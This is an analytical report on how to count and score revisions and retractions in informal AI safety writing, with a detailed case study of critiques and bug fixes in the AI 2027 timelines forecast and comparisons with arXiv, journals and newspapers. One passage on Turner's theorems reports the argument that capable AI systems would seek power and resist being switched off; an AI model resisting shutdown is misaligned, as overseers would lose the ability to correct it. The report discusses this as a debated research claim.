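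Few other lists exist. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern has one, but a forum commenter reports that it was last updated 11 years ago. The blog Nintil has another. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell also have mistakes pages. An organisation's page can include management failures as well as false claims, so an auditor would need to separate the two. The same commenter says that another charity evaluator, Animal Charity Evaluators, removed its mistakes page.

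### Why a longer list can belong to a more careful author

The length of these lists is a poor way to compare authors, because an entry exists only if somebody found the error and the author then admitted it. Careful authors do more to get their errors found and to admit them.

Two hypothetical authors each publish 1,000 claims. The first gets 20 wrong. She gives her sources and shares her calculations, so readers find 15 of the errors, and she lists 12. The second gets 100 wrong. He gives few sources, readers find 40 of the errors, and he lists 4. Her list is three times as long as his, though she made a fifth as many mistakes.

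The number of entries also depends on how much someone writes and how many people read it. In well over half of his entries, Alexander credits another person with pointing out the problem. He added three entries in 2020, when he took his blog offline in June, and 19 over the next two years, after he had relaunched it. This roughly threefold rise in the yearly rate probably doesn't mean that he became three times as careless. A list also grows longer if its author sets a lower bar for inclusion or keeps it for more years.

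A long list of admitted mistakes doesn't prove that an author is careful, either. It could come from a careful author with alert readers, or from someone who makes many mistakes and admits most of them.

Ranking authors by their lists of mistakes would probably also make the lists worse. A writer who loses readers for every admitted error has a reason to list only the more serious ones or take the list down. The highest-ranked authors would then be the ones who admitted the fewest errors.

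A mistakes page is better used to estimate the recording probability, which is the share of known errors that lead to a public revision. An auditor could collect errors that critics have established independently, for example by showing that a figure differs from its source, and check how many the author has acknowledged. If the author had acknowledged 12 of 30 such errors, the recording probability would be about 40%. This estimate would apply only to errors that are easy to establish. The auditor would also need to count corrections noted on the posts themselves, because an author may correct a small error there and reasonably leave it off a list of serious ones.

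### Withdrawals from arXiv

arXiv resembles the forums in that authors publish without referees, but it keeps a better record. An author who loses faith in a paper can withdraw it by posting a new version with a comment explaining why, and the earlier versions stay available. Readers can then see what the paper claimed, that its author has withdrawn it, and usually some reason.

Rao and colleagues collected these cases in a dataset, WithdrarXiv, which covers papers withdrawn by September 2024. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes the dataset and uses it to test whether language models can find serious flaws in papers. The most common category, with 6,018 candidate cases, is factual, methodological and other critical errors that could invalidate a paper's conclusions, including flawed experiments, wrong data analyses and mistakes in proofs.

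arXiv held roughly 2.5 million papers at that time. The 6,018 cases therefore come to about 0.24% of all papers, or one in 400. If authors on a forum with 10,000 posts about AI withdrew posts equally often, the forum would have about 24 full retractions.

The figure is almost 40 times the raw retraction rate that Cokol and colleagues found for biomedical journals in 2007, but this does not show that arXiv papers are 40 times worse. An arXiv author can withdraw a paper without persuading an editor or waiting for an investigation, and a withdrawal carries less suspicion of fraud than a journal retraction. The papers also have not been through peer review, which might have caught some of the errors. Both explanations probably contribute, but the counts alone cannot show how much each does.

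The reasons authors give are often vague. Some comments mention only "some mistakes", and a number of authors used the same sentence about a crucial sign error in equation 1, apparently a template that arXiv once provided. To build a usable test, the researchers removed comments that did not clearly describe an error, repeat versions of the same paper, papers not in English, and errors that a reader could not have found from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code. This left 1,225 cases, about a fifth of the original number. Withdrawal comments therefore seldom give an outsider enough to check what went wrong. The 1,225 cases are not a corrected count of wrong papers, because many of the removed cases involved real errors.

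Authors also withdraw papers for reasons other than error. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which tests whether software can recognise a theorem that somebody has already proved, started from about 2,600 withdrawn mathematics papers. A search of the comments for phrases such as "result was already known" found 33 papers that their authors had withdrawn as duplicates of earlier work, though the proofs may have been sound. Of the 26 papers that the researchers could use, only 12 had comments identifying the earlier work.

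The 0.24% figure has another weakness as a lower bound on the error rate. An author who finds a repairable mistake can post a corrected version instead of withdrawing the paper, and WithdrarXiv does not count these corrections, although some must have changed a main result. Like any revision rate, the figure also leaves out errors that nobody has found.

The arXiv withdrawal rate can't be applied directly to AI safety writing. Much of arXiv is mathematics, physics and computer science, where a gap in a proof or an error in the code can invalidate a result. An author whose argument about AI risk meets a good objection can usually weaken a premise or dispute the interpretation instead of withdrawing the piece. AI safety writing would therefore have a lower withdrawal rate even if its arguments were wrong just as often.

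### Doubts that stay private

A record of withdrawals also misses authors who have changed their minds and told nobody. In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Julia Rohrer and colleagues (2021) invited psychologists to say publicly that they no longer trusted one of their own published findings and to explain why, and published 13 such statements. Their survey of researchers across disciplines suggested that losing confidence in one's own findings is common but rarely made public.

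This is evidence that the recording probability can be low even when the author is the person who found the problem, but it doesn't directly measure that probability for AI safety writing. Researchers who had lost confidence in a finding may have been more willing to answer the survey, and a finding can be true even if its author has come to doubt it. Forum authors usually don't have to worry about co-authors' careers or journal procedures, which should make it easier to admit a mistake. But they have little reason to return to a post that has been ignored for years.

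Critics also sometimes keep quiet about errors. One EA Forum user reported finding a misquotation and a misleading summary of events in a book popular with readers of both forums. He did not name the book because he expected readers to dismiss the small errors as pedantry and dispute the larger ones, and he saw no point in alienating people who liked it. If he was right, he had found real errors, but the book's author could not respond and other readers could not check his claims.

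## Partial retractions: the AI 2027 timelines model and other cases

The timelines forecast behind AI 2027 is much better documented than most informal AI safety writing. Its authors published their code, paid critics for finding errors and dated many of their later edits. Few forum posts get anything like this scrutiny, so this case can't show how often authors revise their work. It does help in deciding how to count a revision in which the authors admit errors but keep their main claim.

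### The April 2025 forecast

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. In the scenario, this happens in March 2027, and AI systems then speed up AI research.

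The simpler of their two models extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks and checks which of the same tasks an AI system completes. A system with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. The model works roughly like this:

- It starts from the 15-minute horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the company Anthropic released in February 2025.
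- Each forecaster chooses the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
- The horizon doubles, at first every 4.5 months.
- Later doublings take the same time (exponential growth), 10% less time each (superexponential growth) or 10% more. Lifland gave these options probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%.
- The model adjusts for cost, for speed, and for the lead that companies' internal systems have over public ones.
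- It then brings the date forward, because AI systems will increasingly help with AI research.

A program ran these steps many times, drawing values from the forecasters' ranges. Both forecasters' median dates were in 2027, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039.

The other model, benchmarks-and-gaps, starts from the date when AI systems match the best human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds time for obstacles that the tasks leave out, such as very large codebases. Using this model, Lifland got a median of 2028, Jurkovic got 2027, and a group of professional forecasters got 2032. Lifland's overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside both models, already had a median of 2030.

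### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous forum writer who works as a computational physicist, published a critique almost as long as the forecast. The main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028, even without any help from AI in research. The horizon t months after the start is

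H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This gives a horizon of about 24 hours after 22.5 months and more than 200 working years after 40 months. The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, so changing the starting horizon doesn't move it.

Peter Johnson, a reader who posted on Reddit and LessWrong, had already noticed this. When he changed the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. He joked that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach advanced AI within a few years. In a blog post on reactions to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had implemented the curve in a quick and dirty way, but replied that nobody should apply the curve to a sloth, because the reasons for expecting superexponential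 growth wouldn't hold at that level of ability.

The AI 2027 team later improved this defence by arguing that the doubling time should depend on how capable the systems are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If you run the 10% rule backwards from 15 minutes, a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years to get there. This deals with the 15-nanosecond case, but it does not show that 10% is the right reduction or that the growth is superexponential at all.

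titotal's stronger point was that the data could not settle the matter. They fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable parameters. The fits were almost equally good, yet by 2030 one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by giving reasons to ignore certain data points. The dates they gave for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The authors agreed with this part of the critique and said they would happily have published it on their own blog.

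### Differences between the code and the write-up

The write-up described fitting an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict when AI systems would match the best humans. titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the result of the fit, and that Jurkovic's central date fell before the range the fit produced. The authors replied that they had listed their own dates in the write-up, with reasons for departing from the fit. They agreed that they had not made this clear enough and added a sentence.

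titotal also objected that the authors had chosen the curve's upper limit by hand. A fit without a chosen limit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. The authors' answer was convincing: that fit put the maximum at about 0.5, when METR's own reference solutions already scored 1.0.

The critique also contained an error. titotal had accused the forecasters of a falsehood for leaving a parameter out of the write-up, but the parameter was listed in a table there. titotal apologised and withdrew the accusation, while maintaining that the write-up was misleading. An auditor who counts partial retractions would have to include this one.

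A graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed a smooth curve rising through METR's data points, was harder to defend. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario's text, shared versions of the graph and suggested that new AI models were landing on the predicted curve. But Lifland had drawn the curve separately from both timelines models, as a rough illustration. It made each doubling 15% easier than the last instead of 10%, and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. A bug discovered long after the critique had also given the curve the wrong shape.

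They apologised, but argued that the mistake had weakened their case. The illustrative curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path, so plotting the real model would have made the new results look like better support for short timelines. That may be true, but people who saw the graph could not tell whether the data fit the model.

### The bug that moved the median by nine months

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. The model includes a multiplier for how much AI systems speed up AI research, with 1 meaning no effect. Run back to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6. Progress in early 2025 would then have been about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. A multiplier below 1 also makes no sense here, because it would mean that AI tools had slowed research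 down.

titotal blamed the equation, which they considered unjustified. The authors eventually traced the problem to a programming mistake. Lifland had meant to interpolate the part of the multiplier above 1, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. If s is the fraction of the progress from the present to a superhuman coder, and the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the two versions are

intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^s

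in the code: 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^s

Both versions give 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end. Halfway through, the intended version gives 1.87 but the code gives 3.06, so the simulated research went too fast between the endpoints. For past dates, where s is negative, the code's version can fall below 1, while the intended version always stays above it.

Correcting this one mistake moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's older data much better, although the exponential curve fit the earliest points worse. The authors said the improvement was partly luck, since they had not tested the model against past data before publishing it, which would have exposed the bug.

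### The replies and the revised figures

Lifland had changed the model before titotal's critique came out. The forecast's page dates his changes to 7 May 2025, but according to titotal they appeared on the site only in June. The changes moved his median from 2027 to 2029 in the simpler model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. In his first reply to titotal, Lifland apologised for updating the forecast quietly.

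In that reply, written on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland conceded a few mistakes. One was an argument that growth was superexponential because companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal had pointed out that a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is, and Lifland and Kokotajlo dropped the argument. They maintained that the critique was too weak to overturn their core conclusion or move their overall median significantly. They also said they hadn't had time to look closely at the section on research speedups, where the bug turned out to be. Lifland later edited the reply to say that a significant change in the median was plausible.

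The full response came late in 2025. With Lifland's parameters, all the fixes together moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These shifts combine fixes for problems that titotal and Johnson raised with a few small improvements that the authors came up with themselves.

The authors paid each critic $500. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, they had offered $100 for an error and at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast. The payments don't show how many errors each critic found, since $500 could cover five small errors or a single important one. Johnson's part is also harder to trace than titotal's. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland credited him with finding problems first but said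 he had never written a long post about them.

### What the two sides still dispute

Lifland and his coauthors still reject most of titotal's critique, and they have moved further from titotal on its main target, superexponential growth. In the model that replaced the original at the end of 2025, Lifland gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, compared with 45% in the original.

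His main argument is that an AI system that beat the best people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because no task that people can do would be too long for it. If progress can reach that point in a finite time, growth can't be exponential throughout, since an exponential curve is finite at every date. He also argues that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. Long tasks depend heavily on planning and correcting mistakes, which are useful almost everywhere, while short tasks each need their own specialised knowledge.

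titotal doubts this for current systems, which learn from huge numbers of examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. They also don't accept that an infinite horizon is a sensible thing to predict. Even if Lifland is right that the curve must eventually bend upwards, his argument doesn't say when. In the AXRP interview he called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's biggest limitations.

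The other dispute is about whether anyone should use such a model. titotal doesn't object to rough models as an exercise, but complains that the authors attached one to a gripping story, surrounded it with graphs and appendices, and promoted it to people who then made life decisions based on it. A LessWrong commenter made the related objection that if the result is very sensitive to parameters the authors choose by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand.

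The AI 2027 team answers that people can't avoid relying on some forecast. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school is betting on how soon AI will change legal work, even if they refuse to think about it. An explicit model with known faults is better than an unexamined hunch, because other people can criticize and improve it. AI 2027 presented its scenario as a best guess and never claimed the certainty of physics. A 30% chance by the end of 2027 would still have been a good reason to take the possibility seriously.

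titotal has the stronger case on the specific faults. The speedup calculation was wrong, the graph did not come from the model, and parts of the write-up were unclear enough that the authors rewrote them. The authors are more persuasive that rough models are worth publishing. The correction itself supports this, since titotal could find the fault only because the authors had published their numbers and code. But that defence holds only if readers know how much of the result came from judgement, and the forecast had no prominent warning about this until December 2025.

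### No retraction, one, five or twelve

Suppose four people independently count the retractions in this record, and all of them read the same pages.

Counting only full retractions gives zero, since the authors never said that their main claim no longer stands. The count rises to one if it includes texts with a partial retraction, because the timelines forecast has one.

A third person counts errors that the authors have admitted, and finds five:

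- the bug in the research speedup
- the use of a graph that neither model had produced
- the bug in the shape of that graph's curve
- the misplaced data point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet
- the argument about shrinking release delays

The fourth person also counts edits that clarified or qualified a statement. On the forecast's page, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer about intuitive judgement and a note that the two models define time horizons differently. They explained that the 4.5-month doubling time was an estimate of the long-term trend, and that the "exponential" case grows faster than exponentially once AI systems help with research. They also clarified two points about RE-Bench. On the AI 2027 website, the team added that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its median forecasts were later. These seven edits bring the fourth person's total to twelve revisions.

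All four answers are defensible, which makes it hard to compare authors. If one auditor counted texts and another counted edits, the AI 2027 team could look twelve times worse under the second method for the same conduct.

The four people might also disagree about what the main claim was. The simpler model's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from 55% to 30% when it was revised. The new figure contradicts the claim that this was more likely than not, but it is consistent with the claim that 2027 was a serious possibility. The authors describe their main claim in the second way, but they did so after seeing the criticism. An auditor who marks core claims in advance should therefore record any probabilities attached to them.

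### Three ways to score a revision

The simplest rule is to record only whether a text has been partly or fully retracted. People would probably agree on that more often than on a number of errors, and the rule doesn't penalise authors for documenting small fixes. But it treats a nine-month error in a forecast the same as one misplaced dot, so the text would still have counted as partly retracted if the dot had been its only mistake.

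A graded rule can separate these cases. One possible scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the author clarified the wording.
- 1: the author corrected an error that did not noticeably change the conclusion.
- 2: the author corrected an error that changed the conclusion but left the main claim standing.
- 3: the author withdrew the main claim.

Of the twelve AI 2027 revisions, seven are grade 0 on this scale, four are grade 1, and one, the speedup bug, is grade 2. The highest grade summarizes a text better than the sum does, because in a sum the four minor errors would count for 4 and the bug for only 2.

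Grading requires judging what the conclusion depended on, and even supporters of AI 2027 disagreed about this. One LessWrong commenter saw the timelines model as a check that the authors' wider view did not conflict with known trends. On that reading, the bug was in a supporting calculation and might deserve a 1. But Lifland said that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to 2028 in significant part because of the model. This suggests that the model influenced the authors' beliefs, so a 2 seems fair.

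The third rule measures how far the conclusion moved. It avoids arguments about severity and is the most useful to someone who relied on the original number. However, the AI 2027 record contains several sizes for what looks like one revision:

| What changed | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Median of the simpler model, after fixing the speedup bug alone | 9 months later |
| Median of the simpler model, after all fixes | 27 months later |
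| Chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, after all fixes | down by about 25 percentage points |
| Kokotajlo's median for AI that outdoes top experts at nearly all mental work | about 2 years later |
| Full automation of coding, in the replacement model | about 3 to 5 years later |

The last figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which attributes much of the change to lower estimates of how far AI would speed up research before coding is fully automated. That is partly a change of view, so counting all of it as error would be wrong. Counting all of the 27 months would also be wrong, because they include improvements to the model as well as repairs, and only the nine months come purely from correcting a mistake.

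How much a 27-month delay matters also depends on how far ahead the forecast looked. The simpler model's original median was about 28 months after publication, so the delay nearly doubled the wait. The same delay would hardly matter for a forecast about the year 2100. The revised median was also well inside Lifland's original 80% interval, so a reader who had used the whole interval had less to correct than one who remembered only the year 2027.

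For most purposes, an auditor should report the highest grade and, if there is a number, the change due to error alone. Many arguments about AI risk contain no number, so the size of the change can't be measured.

### Four revisions of other kinds

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher working on AI risk, published a report that estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, based on multiplying the probabilities of six premises. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to over 10%, but he did not say that the original report contained a mistake. The note should count as a revision but not as an error, unless someone shows that the evidence he had in 2021 supported a higher figure.

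By the third rule, Carlsmith's revision is at least 5 percentage points, compared with about 25 for the AI 2027 model. But percentage points make changes to small probabilities look minor. In odds, his estimate at least doubled, while the AI 2027 estimate fell by a factor of just under three. Odds are therefore better for comparing revisions to small and large probabilities.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which estimates how quickly AI could go from automating some work to automating nearly all of it, is a less certain case. The AI 2027 authors, who took many of their modelling choices from it, say that some of its key parameters were far off. They report that correcting those parameters moves the model's median for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution, from around 2040 to around 2030. This would be a much larger change than any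 single fix to their own model, but they mention it in one sentence, as an example of how ordinary such errors are. Criticism by other authors also isn't a revision until the original author changes something, so it belongs on a list of reported errors that an auditor still needs to check.

METR's time horizons are measurements that other forecasts depend on. In March 2026 METR published a correction that lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every 4.5 months, a 20% cut delays when systems reach any given horizon by only about six weeks. The delay would be somewhat longer if the correction also reduced the measured growth rate. The correction would probably get a grade of 1, although an auditor should also check the forecasts that used the old values.

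Alexander Turner's case is harder to score. In 2021 he and his colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an idealised agent that always chooses the best action for its goal will, for most goals, keep many options open. They interpreted this as seeking power. Writers on AI risk have cited the result as mathematical support for the idea that capable AI systems would resist being switched off. Turner still regards the theorems as valid, but he has since argued that they reveal little about real AI systems, because training does not produce the idealised agents they describe.

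If the main claim was mathematical, nothing has changed and the grade is 0. The grade is 3 if the main claim was that the theorems give a strong reason to expect real AI systems to seek power, because Turner has withdrawn that claim. Turner doubts the inference from the theorems to real systems, though other researchers may still disagree.

### Which way the estimates moved

| Case | Kind of revision | Direction |
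|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 timelines model | Errors admitted, main claim kept | Superhuman coder later |
| Carlsmith's report | Changed judgement | Risk higher |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Error reported by other authors | Transformative AI earlier |
| METR's time horizons | Corrected measurements | Slightly later |
| Turner's theorems | Proofs kept, relevance doubted | Weaker support for one risk argument |

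The AI 2027 fixes made advanced AI look further away, while the reported fix to Davidson's model made it look much closer. These five cases were chosen for their variety, so they can't show whether errors in this writing usually exaggerate the danger or understate it. Critics may also find more errors in one direction, because people tend to check conclusions they doubt. For example, titotal thinks an explosive takeoff is implausible and closely examined a forecast of one.

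An auditor should still record the direction, because it determines how readers should adjust for flaws that nobody has found. Suppose a reader in April 2025 saw the model's 55% and thought there was an even chance that it contained errors as large as those critics later found. If the reader expected any such errors to inflate the estimate by 25 percentage points, the adjusted figure would have been 42.5%. If the reader thought the errors were equally likely to raise or lower the estimate by that amount, the figure would have stayed at 55%, with more uncertainty about whether the model could be trusted.

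## Which errors get noticed: evidence from science and newspapers

A public revision requires a reader who checks a claim, an error the reader can demonstrate, and an author who accepts the point and says so. All three vary from text to text. Famous posts have more readers who might check them, a wrong chip count is easier to demonstrate than a weak inference, and people who dislike a conclusion look harder for mistakes than people who agree with it. Recorded revisions therefore come disproportionately from famous texts, checkable claims and arguments with determined opponents. The timelines model behind AI 2027 was an extreme case, with a large readership, published code and cash payments to critics.

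Nobody seems to have measured which errors get noticed in informal AI safety writing. Researchers have studied this in scientific journals, and they have counted errors and corrections separately in newspapers.

### Retractions in prestigious journals

Fang and Casadevall (2011), in *Retracted Science and the Retraction Index*, compared 17 journals by impact factor, which is the average number of citations in a year to the articles a journal published in the previous two years. The impact factors ranged from 2 to 53.5. For each journal they calculated

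retraction index = 1,000 × retractions from 2001 to 2010 / published articles with abstracts

Retraction Watch's *Is it time for a Retraction Index?* (2011) reports that journals with higher impact factors had higher retraction indexes (p < 0.0001), so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Fang and Casadevall thought greater scrutiny partly explained why high-profile journals have more retractions, according to Times Higher Education's *High-profile titles lead the field in number of retractions*. They also suspected that the rewards of publishing in a top journal tempt authors to hide untidy data or commit fraud. A commenter at Retraction Watch said that eight of the retractions in *Science* involved one physicist, Jan Hendrik Schön. Counting those as one retraction would bring *Science* much closer to *Nature*.

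In *Likelihood of False-Positive Results in High-Impact Journals Publishing Groundbreaking Research*, Agrawal, Sharma and Morrison (2012) argued from Bayesian logic that high-impact journals are more likely to publish false positives. This explanation requires neither fraud nor extra scrutiny.

Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses with experiments that detect 80% of real effects and wrongly report an effect for 5% of false hypotheses. If half the hypotheses are true, the experiments give 400 correct positive results and 25 false ones, so about 6% of the positive results are wrong. If the hypotheses are surprising and only a tenth of them are true, the experiments give 80 correct positives and 45 false ones, so 36% are wrong. A journal that prefers groundbreaking results will publish more from the surprising group. It would then have more wrong results to retract, even if readers checked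 every journal equally carefully.

*Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* also doubts that scrutiny is the main cause. Some low-ranking journals have high retraction rates, and most retracted articles come from low-ranking journals, so editors and readers of those journals must be willing to pursue retractions. But the article acknowledges that nobody can measure this willingness, and that the effect of having more readers is hard to test.

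Even the correlation between a journal's impact factor and its retraction rate is uncertain. *Journal Retraction Rates and Citation Metrics* found no relationship between the retraction index and the impact factor. Journals with higher impact factors had more retractions, but they also published more papers. By contrast, *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) reports that retraction rates are highest among top journals.

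Economics offers more direct evidence, because researchers there have counted the checks themselves. *Replication studies in economics* reports that only 0.1% of publications in the top 50 economics journals between 1974 and 2014 were replications, or attempts to repeat or test earlier work. Replications were more likely for articles with a higher impact and for those by authors from leading institutions. The count includes replications that confirmed the original result, so it shows which work was checked, not just which work was found to be wrong. Prominent work does seem to be checked more often, though it could also be wrong more often.

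This matters for Ord and colleagues' lower bound on P(not A), which relies on a model that adjusts retraction rates for scrutiny. If top journals also publish more false results, the model wrongly attributes some of their extra retractions to scrutiny, and its estimate for the other journals is too high.

Popular forum posts raise the same difficulty. A post arguing that AI will replace all researchers within two years will probably attract more readers than one predicting nothing unusual, and it may also be more likely to be wrong. A high revision rate among popular posts could therefore come from more readers noticing errors or from the posts containing more of them.

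### What happens once somebody reports an error

Many reported problems never lead to a correction. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 analysis of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Only 21.5% of these publications received a correction. Some of the reports were presumably mistaken, so this figure isn't quite the probability that an error gets recorded in a correction.

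An author's incentive to cooperate also depends on who found the error. Lu and colleagues compared the earlier papers of authors who had a retraction with closely matched papers by others. After the retraction, citations to the earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year, but the loss disappeared if the authors had reported the error themselves. If forum readers react similarly, an author who finds a mistake first has little to lose by announcing it, while an author caught by a critic has more reason to resist. However, the comparison may overstate the benefit of self-reporting, because the errors people report themselves are probably more innocent.

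A retraction then has to reach people who believed the claim. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) tested a prediction from a computer model of how news spreads. In the model, people tell each other about a false finding and later about its retraction. Only people who have heard the finding are interested in the retraction, so news of the retraction spreads more easily when the finding is widely known.

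One study matched each of 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with papers from the same year, journal and field that had as many citations up to the year of the retraction but were not retracted. Over the next five years, the most cited retracted papers lost the most citations relative to their matches. Their proportional losses were mostly larger too, although the difference between papers with 9 to 30 earlier citations and those with more than 30 could have been due to chance. Highly cited papers also got more online attention in the year around the retraction, with about 0.2 more mentions for each additional earlier citation.

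Memon and colleagues started with papers that journals had already retracted, so they measured how well a retraction works, not how likely anyone is to find the error. The title could suggest otherwise. Their result still matters for counting revisions, because an auditor who collects the revisions people talk about will find the famous ones and miss many of the rest, even if obscure authors correct their posts just as often.

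### Errors and corrections in newspapers

For newspapers, researchers have estimated the number of errors as well as counted the corrections. The method for estimating errors goes back to Mitchell Charnley, who in 1936 sent 1,000 articles from three local papers to the people cited in them and asked them to look for errors. They found errors in 46% of the articles.

Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, repeated this on a much larger scale. His team sent each of 4,800 stories from 14 American newspapers to one of its main sources, and 68% of the sources replied. They reported a factual error, such as a misquotation or a wrong name, in 48% of the stories, and a subjective error, such as missing information that made a story misleading, in 46.5% (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012, *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*).

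About three in five stories had an error of one kind or the other; Stray's blog post on the research gives 61%. But the European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006), reprinted from a Swiss newspaper, says that 61% of stories contained *factual* inaccuracies. Using that figure would overstate the share of stories with factual errors by 13 percentage points.

Maier then checked whether ten newspapers had corrected the factual errors that sources reported. Slate, the online magazine, and Maier's own essay in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* give the main figures:

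| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Stories sent to sources | 3,600 |
| Sources who replied | about 2,480 (69%) |
| Stories with a factual error | 1,220 |
| Factual errors in those stories | 2,615 |
| Flawed stories whose source had told the newspaper | 130 |
| Flawed stories with a published correction | 23 |

About 49% of the checked stories had a factual error, and the newspapers corrected 1.9% of the flawed ones. Corrections therefore appeared for 0.9% of all checked stories, so an error rate based on corrections would have been too low by a factor of 53. The best of the ten newspapers corrected 4.2% of its flawed stories.

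Complaining made little difference. Newspapers corrected four (3%) of the 130 stories whose sources said they had reported the errors to the paper, and 19 (1.7%) of the other 1,090 flawed stories. With so few corrections, the difference could easily be due to chance. Many sources thought the errors too trivial to report. Others expected a correction to achieve nothing, or feared that the paper would retaliate. Yet Maier cites surveys in which most American newspaper editors and reporters said that a correction "always" follows a detected error. An author's statement that they correct every mistake they learn of is therefore weak evidence of how often they do.

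The number of corrections can also change quickly without any change in accuracy. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter corrections policy, it acknowledged nearly as many errors in one month as in the previous two years. *The New York Times* printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004, according to Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007). Between those years, it began publishing a phone number and email address for complaints. Slate argued that the increase probably reflected rigour. Swiss newspapers had no corrections columns, yet Porlezza and colleagues found factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories they audited.

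Maier assumed that the sources were right about the facts, but reporters often disagree with them. A 1982 study by Tillinghast concluded that much of what people perceive as error is a difference of opinion. The higher Swiss rate may also mean that Swiss sources are stricter, since they rated the errors they reported as less serious on average than American sources did. An Irish study, in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves, found errors in 29 of them (54%). This is close to the American figure, which gives some reassurance that the sources can be trusted.

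### Errors that are easy to show

Maier looked for corrections only to factual errors, such as wrong names and addresses, because he expected little dispute over them. That excluded many errors, since sources in his larger audit reported subjective errors in almost as many stories as factual ones. Subjective errors also seemed to damage sources' trust more. In the American sample, the severity of a story's subjective errors had a correlation of −0.62 with the source's trust in the story, compared with −0.46 for factual errors.

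Yet factual errors dominate the corrections in *The New York Times*, according to Newswatch. Nobody counted the newspaper's subjective errors, so this can't show exactly how large the bias is, but we would expect this pattern if editors correct misspelled names and defend misleading emphasis. Similarly, an author writing about AI risk can fix a date without conceding anything, but if they admit that a central inference fails, they may have to give up the conclusion.

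In Maier's data, newspapers seemed more likely to correct front-page stories and stories with many errors or especially serious ones. With only 23 corrections to analyse, he could not rule out chance.

### Friends and opponents

The evidence on opposition is thinner. In the late 1960s, William Blankenburg studied two newspapers on the American West Coast and found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. On forums where authors and their most expert readers often know each other, those readers may likewise fail to report errors that a stranger would report.

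Opponents can also distort the apparent direction of errors. Suppose a collection of posts contains 50 errors that exaggerate the risk from AI and 50 that understate it. Sceptics are the most active critics and get 20 of the exaggerations corrected, while everyone else gets five of the understatements corrected. An auditor would then see 25 corrections, 80% of them towards lower risk, even though the errors were evenly balanced. The same errors could produce the opposite record if the most active critics thought the posts too complacent.

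### Why the newspaper rate does not carry over

The newspapers' 1.9% cannot always be used to convert a forum's revision rate into an error rate. For a forum with a revision rate of 2%, the conversion would give an error rate of 106%, which is impossible. Authors on such a forum must correct a larger share of their errors than the newspapers did.

One good reason to expect this is that forum critics can object in the comments and authors can correct a post in a minute. Many bloggers say that online errors are therefore noticed and fixed faster, though Maier thought independent researchers should test the claim. Another is that most of the newspaper errors were minor. American sources rated the severity of the factual errors at 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and few editors would print a correction for a slightly wrong job title.

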